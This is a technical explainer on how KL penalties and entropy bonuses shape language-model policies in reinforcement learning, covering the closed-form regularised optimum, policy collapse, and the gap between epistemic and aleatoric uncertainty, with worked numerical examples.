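# KL and entropy regularisation, epistemic uncertainty and Thompson sampling in language-model reinforcement learning

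## Language-model training as a choice under uncertainty

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over answers. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving scores, such a distribution is called a policy, written $\pi(a \mid x)$ for an answer $a$ to a prompt $x$. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text, then put it through post-training, further stages that make it useful as an assistant or a problem solver. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scorer rates them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers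 more probable.

Two additions to this procedure are common. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a fixed reference policy, usually the model that training started from. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many answers. Both can keep the policy from settling on a few answers too early. Whether they also direct it towards the answers most worth trying depends on what the learner does not yet know about the scores.

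### Prompts, answers and scores

The simplest description of this kind of training is a contextual bandit. In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts, pulls one arm per round, and sees only what that arm pays. In the contextual version, the gambler also gets some information before each choice. For a language model, the prompt is the context, a whole answer is the action, and the score is the reward. The round then ends. Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, call this the standard paradigm for post-training with reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, already described training this way, with each episode consisting of a random customer prompt, one response and one reward.

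One can also treat each token as a separate action and the text so far as the state of the environment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) compares the two views. In the token view, the reward still arrives only at the end, and the environment is deterministic because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. The main appeal of the bandit view is that it needs no intermediate states or transitions. It fits less well when a model acts in several steps, such as calling a tool, reading the result and calling another. Such work may need the longer horizon of ordinary reinforcement learning.

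A language model differs from a row of slot machines in its number of arms. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. A training run tries only a tiny fraction of them, so learning depends on generalisation, where a score for one answer also changes the probabilities of similar answers.

The scores come from two main sources. One is the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate network that learns to predict people's preferences from their comparisons of answers. For InstructGPT, hired labelers ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. The reward model was then trained so that the difference between two answers' scores gives the log odds that a labeler prefers the first. If the first answer scores 1 point higher, the model predicts that labelers will prefer it in about 73% of comparisons.

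Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final answer, compares it with 77 and returns 1 or 0. For code, the check usually consists of unit tests, which run the program on inputs with known outputs. Many recipes use both automatic checks and reward models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had one stage of reinforcement learning with only rule-based rewards and a later stage that added preference rewards from trained models for helpfulness and safety.

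### One step of GRPO

Many algorithms can turn scores into an update. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the scorer returns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each answer then receives an advantage, a measure of how much better it did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

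Suppose that two of eight answers pass a check and score 1, while the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. A clipping rule limits how far one batch can push any token's probability. The KL penalty, which GRPO places directly in the loss, pulls the policy back towards the reference. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04. GRPO saves memory by using the group average in place of the additional network that PPO, an older algorithm, needs to predict rewards.

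Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail, a side effect that Lambert discusses. A correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 when it is the only success among eight, compared with 1.73 when there are two. Some later variants drop the division, which weakens the signal from hard prompts where success is rare. In either version, a rare success affects the advantages only if it appears in the group. If all eight answers fail, every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty moves the policy.

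### Exploration, exploitation and regret

A gambler who has found a machine that pays fairly well can keep pulling its arm, which is exploitation, or spend some rounds on machines that might pay better, which is exploration. The dilemma exists because a bandit shows only the reward of the chosen action and stays silent about the rest. Regret is the usual measure of how well a learner handles it. If $r(a)$ is the expected reward of action $a$, $a^*$ is the best action and $a_t$ the one chosen in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

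$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl( r(a^*) - r(a_t) \bigr).$$

Suppose two actions have expected rewards of 0.6 and 0.8. A learner that always chooses the first loses an expected 0.2 per round compared with the second, and this loss, called regret, reaches 200 after a thousand rounds. A learner that spends 50 rounds on the first action and then switches permanently to the second has a total regret of 10. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) uses Bayesian regret, which is the average regret over possible problems, weighted by their prior probability. Some regret is unavoidable because a learner that starts in ignorance has to lose some reward while finding out which action is best, but good algorithms keep regret growing slowly.

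Regret adds up the reward lost in every round, which suits a system that serves users while it learns. In a search for a new molecule, only the best molecule found may matter. Simple regret, the measure for this case, is the gap between the best possible reward and the best reward seen so far.

GRPO explores by sampling answers at random from the policy, so low-probability answers appear occasionally. If a better answer has a probability of one in a thousand, a group of 64 samples has about a 6% chance of containing it. At one in a million, the chance is below 0.01%. Policy collapse occurs when the policy concentrates on a few answers before it has sampled better ones. Training then keeps comparing near-copies of the same answers, and their scores do little to change the policy.

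### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. For a policy over a finite set of answers to one prompt, it is

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a).$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A policy that gives four answers a probability of 0.25 each has an entropy of $\log 4$, about 1.39 nats, the maximum for four answers. If one answer has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy falls to about 0.17 nats, and a policy that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so switching the 0.97 to any of the other three answers, good or bad, leaves it unchanged.

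The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If the reference policy gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2$, or about 0.37 nats. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.037, so the shift improves the objective only if it raises the expected reward by more than that. The order of the two distributions matters, since exchanging them in the formula gives 0.51 nats.

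A KL penalty and an entropy bonus can pull in opposite directions. Suppose the reference policy assigns a probability of 0.99 to one of two possible answers. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them has the highest possible entropy and so receives the largest bonus, but it also receives a large KL penalty because its divergence from the reference is about 1.61 nats.

The KL penalty protects abilities from the model's earlier training, and in RLHF it also limits the damage when the policy produces answers that the reward model overrates. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Researchers add the entropy bonus to encourage exploration by stopping the policy from becoming deterministic early on, though O'Donoghue notes that methods of this kind lack regret guarantees.

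### Two kinds of uncertainty

A person can learn a biased coin's probability of heads, $p$, by flipping it repeatedly. If they start out believing that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then after 10 flips with 7 heads, their belief about $p$ has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.13. The standard deviation falls to 0.045 after 100 flips with 70 heads, and to 0.014 after 1,000 flips with 700 heads. This shrinking spread is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. The next flip remains as random as ever. If $p$ is actually 0.7, and heads count as 1 and tails as 0, a single flip always has a standard deviation of 0.46. This randomness in the outcome itself is aleatoric uncertainty.

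A single prediction does not reveal which kind of uncertainty lies behind it. A person who has never seen the coin and a person who has established over many flips that it is fair will both put the chance of heads at 50%. Another flip would change the first person's estimate considerably, but the second person's hardly at all.

Language models show the same ambiguity in their predictions of text. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two unfinished sentences about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so a model that is uncertain there lacks knowledge. "Vänern is" can continue in many natural ways, and no amount of training would remove that variety. The entropy of the model's prediction may be high in both cases, so the researchers needed outside information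 to tell them apart. They used a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth, and classed the small model's uncertainty as epistemic where the larger model was confident and the small one was not.

In reinforcement learning, the uncertainty that matters is about the reward, and a learner should respond differently to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) argues that a region with high aleatoric uncertainty is unlikely to be worth exploring, because its outcomes may be mere noise, like the readings of a bad sensor. A region is promising when its epistemic uncertainty is high, since the learner can learn something by visiting it.

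The scores given to language-model outputs are often noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed about 73% of the time. In the earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labelers picked the best of four texts and matched the researchers' choices in only 38% of cases for sentiment and 46% for summaries, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

Automatic checkers also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes these mistakes by two rates, the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts, $\rho^+$, and the share of correct answers that it rejects, $\rho^-$. If the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct, mistakes shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers by the factor $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. With 5% false acceptances and 15% false rejections, correct answers score 0.85 on average and wrong ones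 0.05, so the difference is 0.8 instead of a perfect checker's 1.

Not all of this is strictly aleatoric. A program that compares strings always returns the same verdict on the same answer, so repeating the check does not average out its mistakes. A trained reward model likewise gives each answer one fixed score, even though the people whose judgments it learned from disagreed. The score of a given answer varies by chance when a new human rater grades it, another language model samples a verdict, or a noisy laboratory measurement supplies the reward.

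Epistemic uncertainty does not require noisy rewards. Even with a perfect checker, the reward of an answer the policy has never written is unknown, except for what similar answers suggest. Noise prolongs this uncertainty because one score is no longer enough to determine an answer's expected reward.

A noisy grader has accepted one answer to a prompt in 100 of 200 trials and another answer to the same prompt in 1 of 2. Both answers have an average score of 0.5 and the same mix of verdicts. Under the same uniform prior as in the coin example, the chance that the true acceptance rate exceeds 0.6 is about 0.2% for the first answer and 35% for the second, so a learner looking for a better answer should try the second again.

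Training with fixed coefficients maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty, plus the entropy bonus if there is one. The resulting policy, the regularised optimum, still gives some probability to both answers. Its randomness might depend on the thin evidence behind the second answer, on the noise in the verdicts, or on neither. Thompson sampling provides a standard of comparison because it acts on a random draw from a belief about the rewards, so its choices depend directly on the amount of evidence behind each answer.

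## What the KL penalty and the entropy bonus do to the policy

The regularised optimum has a closed form, so we can calculate the optimal policy for given KL and entropy coefficients, but training may end at a different policy. Much of the dispute about policy collapse is over whether it comes from the optimum itself or from the way training approaches it.

### The regularised optimum

Consider one prompt with finitely many answers, and leave out the entropy bonus for the moment. Training then maximises

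$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}.$$

The solution multiplies each reference probability by an exponential function of the reward:

$$\pi_\beta(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\beta(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)} + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

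$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and its divergence is zero only at $\pi = \pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the single best policy. Dymetman (2026) adds in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that if a network can represent only some policies, maximising the objective means finding the one with the smallest divergence from $\pi_\beta$.

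Suppose a prompt has three answers. The reference policy gives probability 0.90 to a wrong answer, 0.09 to a correct one, and 0.01 to a second correct one that perhaps uses an unusual method. The rewards are 0, 1 and 1. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities of the two correct answers by $e$, about 2.72, and after rescaling the three probabilities are about 0.77, 0.21 and 0.02. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The wrong answer's probability falls almost to zero, and those of the correct answers rise to about 0.90 and 0.10.

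The two correct answers keep their 9:1 ratio in both cases. Dividing one probability by another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(a)}{\pi_\beta(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 for any β. The formula depends only on the reference policy, the rewards and β, not on how many times anyone has scored an answer.

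The effect of a given β depends on the reward scale and the reference policy. For rewards of 0 and 1, Dymetman calculates the β at which 90% of the optimal policy's answers are correct. It is 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time, as in the example, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Many training runs use far smaller values. At β = 0.001, one unit of reward multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1000}$, a number with 435 digits.

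### Adding an entropy bonus

With an entropy bonus, the objective contains $\log \pi(a)$ twice, and the two terms combine:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a) \bigl[\, r(a) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a) - (\alpha + \beta) \log \pi(a) \,\bigr].$$

The same argument as before gives the optimum, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive in this general form:

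$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)}{\alpha+\beta}\right).$$

This is the optimum for a KL penalty with coefficient α + β and a reference flattened by raising each probability to the power β/(α+β) and rescaling. The two objectives differ only by a constant, so adding the entropy bonus has the same effect as strengthening the KL penalty and flattening the reference.

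Setting α = β makes the power one half, so the ratio between the two correct answers changes from 9:1 to its square root, 3:1. With an entropy bonus and no KL penalty, the policy no longer depends on the reference, and the two answers become equally likely.

| Setting | Wrong answer | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| β = 1, α = 0 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
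| β = 0.1, α = 0 | 0.0004 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| β = 0.1, α = 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| β = 0, α = 0.1 | 0.00002 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Flattening the reference policy is riskier over all possible texts than over three answers. Suppose the reference policy gives one good answer a probability of one half and spreads the other half evenly over $10^{12}$ strings of nonsense. If the good answer has a reward of 1 and the nonsense 0, a KL penalty with β = 0.1 makes the good answer about 22,000 times as likely as all the nonsense together. With α = β = 0.05, the total coefficient is the same, but taking the square root of the reference probabilities raises the total weight of the nonsense a millionfold relative to the good answer. Under the optimal policy, nonsense is then about 45 times as likely as the good answer.

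Researchers usually measure a language model's entropy token by token. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines policy entropy as the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the tokens in the model's own answers. This average also reflects differences in wording, so it can be high for a model that has one solution and many ways of phrasing it.

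### How the two terms slow collapse

The reward term on its own favours answers that are already common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses a policy with one adjustable score, or logit, per outcome. Under exact gradient ascent, each logit changes at a rate equal to the outcome's probability times its advantage. In the three-answer example, the average reward under the reference policy is 0.1, so both correct answers start with an advantage of 0.9. The common answer's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.081 and the rare one's at 0.009, so the ratio of their probabilities grows beyond 9:1 even though their rewards are equal.

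Sinha and colleagues write that their equation holds regardless of entropy bonuses or KL regularisation. It describes the reward term alone, though, and the extra terms do change where training should end. They act like an adjustment to the reward, which becomes

$$r(a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)} - \alpha \log \pi(a).$$

As an answer becomes less likely, its adjusted reward rises. At the regularised optimum, all adjusted rewards are equal and the policy stops changing. In the example with β = 0.1 and no entropy bonus, every answer has an adjusted reward of 0.77, which is 0 + 0.77 for the wrong answer and 1 − 0.23 for each correct answer.

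In practice, this correction works less well once an answer has become very rare. Training usually estimates the KL penalty from the policy's own samples, so a rare answer seldom appears in a batch and seldom benefits directly from its higher adjusted reward.

Random sampling also narrows a policy. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) study models that must find a path between two nodes of a graph. They prove that, without a KL penalty, the policy on average moves no closer to an even spread over the valid next steps, even after it has stopped making mistakes. Each correct path the model samples becomes more likely to be sampled again. The theorem covers plain policy gradients, where every correct answer causes an update. GRPO makes no such update when all answers in a group are correct, because their advantages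 are zero.

A second theorem in the same work shows that, with a KL penalty, the policy settles where each step's probability is proportional to its base-model probability times an exponential function of its chance of being on a valid path. Some steps may instead drop to zero probability. The penalty therefore preserves some probability for a valid step that the base model rarely takes, but it also keeps that step from gaining much.

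Experiments with a one-layer transformer on a 100-node graph matched this. Without the penalty, the model reached 100% training accuracy and eventually produced only one path for each pair of nodes. Further training then lowered its accuracy on new pairs. Stronger penalties preserved more paths but lowered training accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps when the base model is already capable and can hold back a weak one.

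Larger models show a similar loss of variety. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training a search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links steeper falls in entropy to worse calibration, a larger gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

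*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracked a policy trained with GRPO for 450 steps. Between steps 50 and 150, the policy's entropy declined while it began to fail more of the problems it had previously solved. A variant of the method that reviewed old problems kept entropy near 0.7 to 0.8 and reduced the number of forgotten problems from roughly 190 to 155. The higher entropy may be a by-product of retaining more solutions, so the comparison does not show that low entropy causes forgetting.

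High entropy can also be a bad sign. In the unstable runs of *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026), the reward collapsed just as entropy rose sharply. Suppressing updates to the tokens with the largest predicted increases in entropy made training more stable. A bonus that always pushes entropy up would be unsuitable for such a run.

### What else the KL penalty does

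Besides slowing collapse, the penalty protects earlier abilities and limits the damage from reward-model errors. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, write that the penalty should also reduce drift away from natural language.

The reference policy protects against errors in the reward model, but the closed form shows that a small enough β removes this protection. Suppose a reward model overrates a meaningless answer by one point, and the reference policy gives that answer a probability of one in a billion. At β = 0.1, the answer's odds grow by a factor of 22,000 and it remains very rare. At β = 0.04, the factor is $e^{25}$, about 72 billion, and the answer becomes 72 times as likely as all the others together.

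The KL penalty also protects earlier abilities only partly. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tested KL penalties with β = 0.001 and β = 0.01 on mathematics and coding. On coding, where the initial model could already solve nearly every problem within 64 attempts, the stronger penalty preserved most of this coverage but sharply limited further gains. On mathematics, both penalties limited gains, and the models still forgot more of what they had learned than models that trained again on their own past successes. A penalty toward a fixed reference cannot protect abilities the model acquired after the reference was saved.

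### When the optimum itself is concentrated

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every answer nonzero probability, the regularised optimum does too. This rules out complete collapse at the optimum, but an answer's probability can still be far too small to matter in any training run.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that common settings make the optimal policy itself narrow, even with perfect optimisation and unlimited computing power. Both of their reasons follow from the odds formula. First, small differences in reward can change the odds enormously. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the higher-reward answer is about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other under the optimal policy. Second, answers with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the reference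 policy, so lowering β does not make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely at the optimum. Within each batch it picks an anchor $z$, the answer above a quality threshold that has the highest reference probability. Every other answer $y$ above the threshold then receives the reward

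$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \bigl( \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \bigr).$$

In the three-answer example at β = 0.1, the rare correct answer's reward rises from 1 to 1.22. This offsets its 9:1 disadvantage, so the optimal policy gives each correct answer a probability of about 50%.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tried this on a task with two correct answers. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, had to output 1 or 2 at random in a set format. With ordinary KL regularisation, all but one run collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the base model preferred. Many MARA runs gave both numbers about equally often.

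The closed form explains only part of this result. When the rewards are equal, the optimal policy keeps the base model's ratio between the probabilities of 1 and 2, so the closed form doesn't explain why some runs settled on the less likely number. The likely cause is the training dynamics that Sinha et al. and Wang et al. describe.

The gains were smaller in more realistic tasks. On open-ended chat, GRPO's answers scored an average of 1.32 under a separate reward model, while answers from the two versions of MARA averaged 1.45 and 1.60, with standard errors of about 0.1. MARA improved most measures of diversity, but not the one based on similarity of meaning. In a search for drug-like molecules with 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules and the standard method found 6,569. On a second task, MARA found 5,635 and the standard method 5,433. With a stricter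 threshold and a different value for one scale parameter, the standard method found slightly more molecules on the second task, 1,488 compared with MARA's 1,404.

Sinha and colleagues propose a different correction, which divides each reward by the estimated probability of its outcome. The policy then settles at probabilities proportional to the rewards. In the three-answer example, these probabilities are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. In a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, GRPO settled on one, while the corrected version found them all.

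Dymetman argues that collapse can also come from limits on what a network can represent. With rewards of 0 and 1, the ideal optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers as β approaches zero, which preserves those answers' relative probabilities. When β is exactly zero, any policy that always answers correctly is equally good, including one that repeats a single answer. A real network may be unable to match the restricted reference policy, but it can easily memorise one correct answer.

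Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens that count as correct when the first and last tokens match. In the trained model, each token's probability depends only on the token before it, so the last token cannot depend directly on the first. At β = 0.2, the model put 97% of its probability on three sequences that each repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one sequence. At the smallest values of β, its entropy was about 0.04 nats, compared with about 2.0 for the ideal optimum.

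The limits of the network do not explain the last step of this narrowing. A model that copies the preceding token can spread its probability over all three repeated sequences. It would score higher on the regularised objective than a model that produces only one of them, because it is always correct and stays closer to the reference. Gradient ascent must therefore have stopped short of the best policy available.

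### Changing the strength or direction of the penalty

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested whether a larger β would prevent the collapse that a small one allows. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, peaked, and then continued training with that best version as the reference policy. Without a KL penalty, the score fell immediately. Values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the fall, and β = 1 prevented it by stopping nearly all progress.

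How well a strong penalty works also depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared six values of β with a method that replays correct solutions found during training. On a meal-planning task, where the initial policy was diverse, β = 0.3 gave a diversity score of 0.93, compared with 0.56 for replay, and solved slightly more problems within eight attempts. On a mathematical task, the same β again gave more diversity than replay but solved 21% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 82% for replay.

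Other researchers have changed the direction of the divergence. The usual penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is called reverse KL. It averages over the trained policy's answers, so it heavily penalises answers that are unlikely under the reference, but penalises dropping some of the reference's answers much less. Forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the reference's answers and becomes very large if the policy drops any of them. In Huang and colleagues' runs, raising β cut reverse KL drastically and forward KL much less, which is consistent with a policy that stays within the reference's range but covers only part of it.

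Forward KL has a different optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, when some answer with the highest reward has a non-zero reference probability, it is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\Lambda - r(a)},$$

with $\Lambda$ chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.1 the three-answer example gives about 0.089, 0.820 and 0.091. The wrong answer keeps far more probability than under reverse KL, and the correct answers are still at 9:1. Forward KL punishes abandoning an answer more severely, but it does not raise a rare correct answer relative to a common one with the same reward.

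Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, nevertheless report large benefits from forward KL. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries and measured pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts is correct. On a second set of database questions from other domains, the base model scored 93.2%, GRPO without a penalty and GRPO with reverse KL both scored 80.6%, and GRPO with forward KL scored 85.7%. On mathematics, which the training had not covered, the average score was 60.4 for the base model, 52.4 for GRPO without a penalty, 48.5 with reverse KL and 61.0 with forward KL.

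These runs differed in more than the direction of the KL divergence, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from direction. The forward-KL method applied its penalty only to questions that the base model already answered reliably, and computed it from stored correct answers. It therefore kept training the policy on old successes while leaving it free to explore on other questions.

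The distinction is also less clean in practice than in theory. Summing the KL divergence over all possible answers is infeasible, so training estimates it from samples, and Shah and colleagues show that an accurate estimate of the divergence can still give the wrong gradient. One common estimator has an average gradient of zero when placed directly in the loss, so it adds noise but no systematic pull towards the reference. GRPO's estimator does pull the policy back, but its gradient differs from that of the reverse KL over whole answers. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO's version may in effect estimate the forward KL. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the configuration with the correct gradient produced models that did better on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

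### Recipes without the penalty

Some developers leave out the KL term. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, has none. Dymetman reports the argument that the penalty is too conservative for models that learn to write long chains of reasoning. Such a model may need to move far from its starting point. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also sets β to zero, citing earlier findings that the penalty can do harm when the reward is exact. An automatic check is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, which weakens one of the main reasons for the penalty. DeepSeek-R1 kept the term, but with a coefficient of only 0.001.

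Even without the KL penalty, a policy that learns from its own samples tends towards solutions with a small KL divergence from the starting model, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* points out. This tendency has limits when training continues through a series of tasks. In *Reasoning Portability* (2026), models with a weak or absent KL constraint sometimes lost the ability to learn new tasks altogether, because the gradients had become too small to move the policy out of its initial pattern. Shah and colleagues also found that the penalty can stabilise asynchronous training, in which a model learns from answers written by an older version of itself.

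## Why the regularised policy cannot tell ignorance from noise

The closed form of the regularised optimum does not depend on how many times anyone has scored an answer. It assumes the true rewards are known, but in practice training uses estimates. A careful learner could keep a probability distribution over the rewards and average the objective over it. The amount of evidence would still drop out of the objective, because expected reward is linear in the reward function.

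### The proof

Let $D$ be everything a learner has observed about the answers to one prompt. The learner's posterior, its belief about the unknown rewards given $D$, assigns each answer a mean reward $\bar r_D(a)$. For any policy, the average of the regularised objective over this belief is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[J(\pi; r) \mid D\bigr] = \sum_a \pi(a)\, \bar r_D(a) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \alpha H(\pi) = J(\pi; \bar r_D).$$

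The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so the reward term depends only on the mean rewards. Averaging does not change the KL penalty or the entropy bonus, because neither contains the reward. If a second history $D'$ gives the same mean rewards as the first, and α, β and the reference are also the same, then each policy has the same objective value under both histories. The same policy therefore maximises the objective in both cases, even if the two beliefs differ in every other respect.

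Conversely, solving the closed form for the reward shows that if two histories have the same optimum, their mean rewards can differ only by a constant added to every answer. The regularised optimum therefore preserves the mean rewards up to that constant, but no other information about the belief, such as its variance or whether the estimates for two answers are likely to be wrong together.

The linearity is an old observation in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the best policy under a belief about rewards is the optimal policy for the mean reward. This replaces a difficult minimisation with an ordinary planning problem. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends the result to continuous states and actions. Neither theorem includes a KL penalty or an entropy bonus,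 but adding these terms does not affect the argument because they do not contain the reward.

A learner making a final decision needs only the mean reward of each answer. If the policy had to answer one last prompt, a poorly tested answer with a mean reward of 0.5 would be as good a choice as a well-tested answer with the same mean. How well an answer has been tested matters when the policy's answers also supply the data for further training. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, stress that a learner must then consider how its actions affect what it will observe later. The regularised objective includes the expected reward of the next answer but not the value of what the policy would learn from that answer's score.

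### Two answers and three histories

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, β is 0.1, and there is no entropy bonus. A noisy grader has accepted A in 600 of 1,000 trials, an average of 0.60. B has an average of 0.50, from either 1 acceptance in 2 trials or 500 in 1,000. The odds of A against B at the regularised optimum are

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{0.60 - 0.50}{0.1}\right) = e \approx 2.72,$$

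so B gets a probability of $1/(1+e)$, about 27%. The number of trials never enters the calculation. A learner with a uniform prior reaches the same figure, because its mean for B is exactly 0.5 after either history and its mean for A rounds to 0.60.

B might also pay exactly 0.5 every time, with no randomness at all. Its mean is still 0.5 and its probability still 27%.

| What the learner has seen of B | Standard deviation of the belief about B's mean | Standard deviation of B's next score | B's probability at the optimum |
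|---|---|---|---|
| 1 acceptance in 2 trials | 0.22 | 0.5 | 27% |
| 500 acceptances in 1,000 trials | 0.016 | 0.5 | 27% |
| A known, constant score of 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 27% |

As in the earlier example of the noisy grader, B is worth testing again only when it has had few trials. After two trials, there is a 35% chance that B is better than A. After 1,000 trials, the chance is a few in a million, so further tests of B would be wasted.

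The first two rows show why the variance of the scores does not measure ignorance. In both, the next score has a variance of 0.25. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) offers one measure of epistemic uncertainty, the variance of the expected score across the possibilities that the learner still considers. By this measure, 0.05 of the variance is epistemic after two trials, and the remaining 0.20 is chance. After 1,000 trials, the epistemic part is about 0.0002. A learner can separate the two parts only if it keeps a belief about the expected score, or at least a count of trials.

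The amount of data can still affect the policy by moving the mean. Suppose the learner starts with an optimistic prior, equivalent to having already seen four acceptances and one rejection of each answer. Its mean for B is 0.71 after two trials and 0.50 after 1,000, while its mean for A is 0.60. The optimal policy then chooses B about 76% of the time after two trials and 27% after 1,000. The optimistic prior steers the policy towards poorly tested answers because the two histories no longer have equal means, and a pessimistic prior would steer it away from them for the same reason.

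### A posterior over answers

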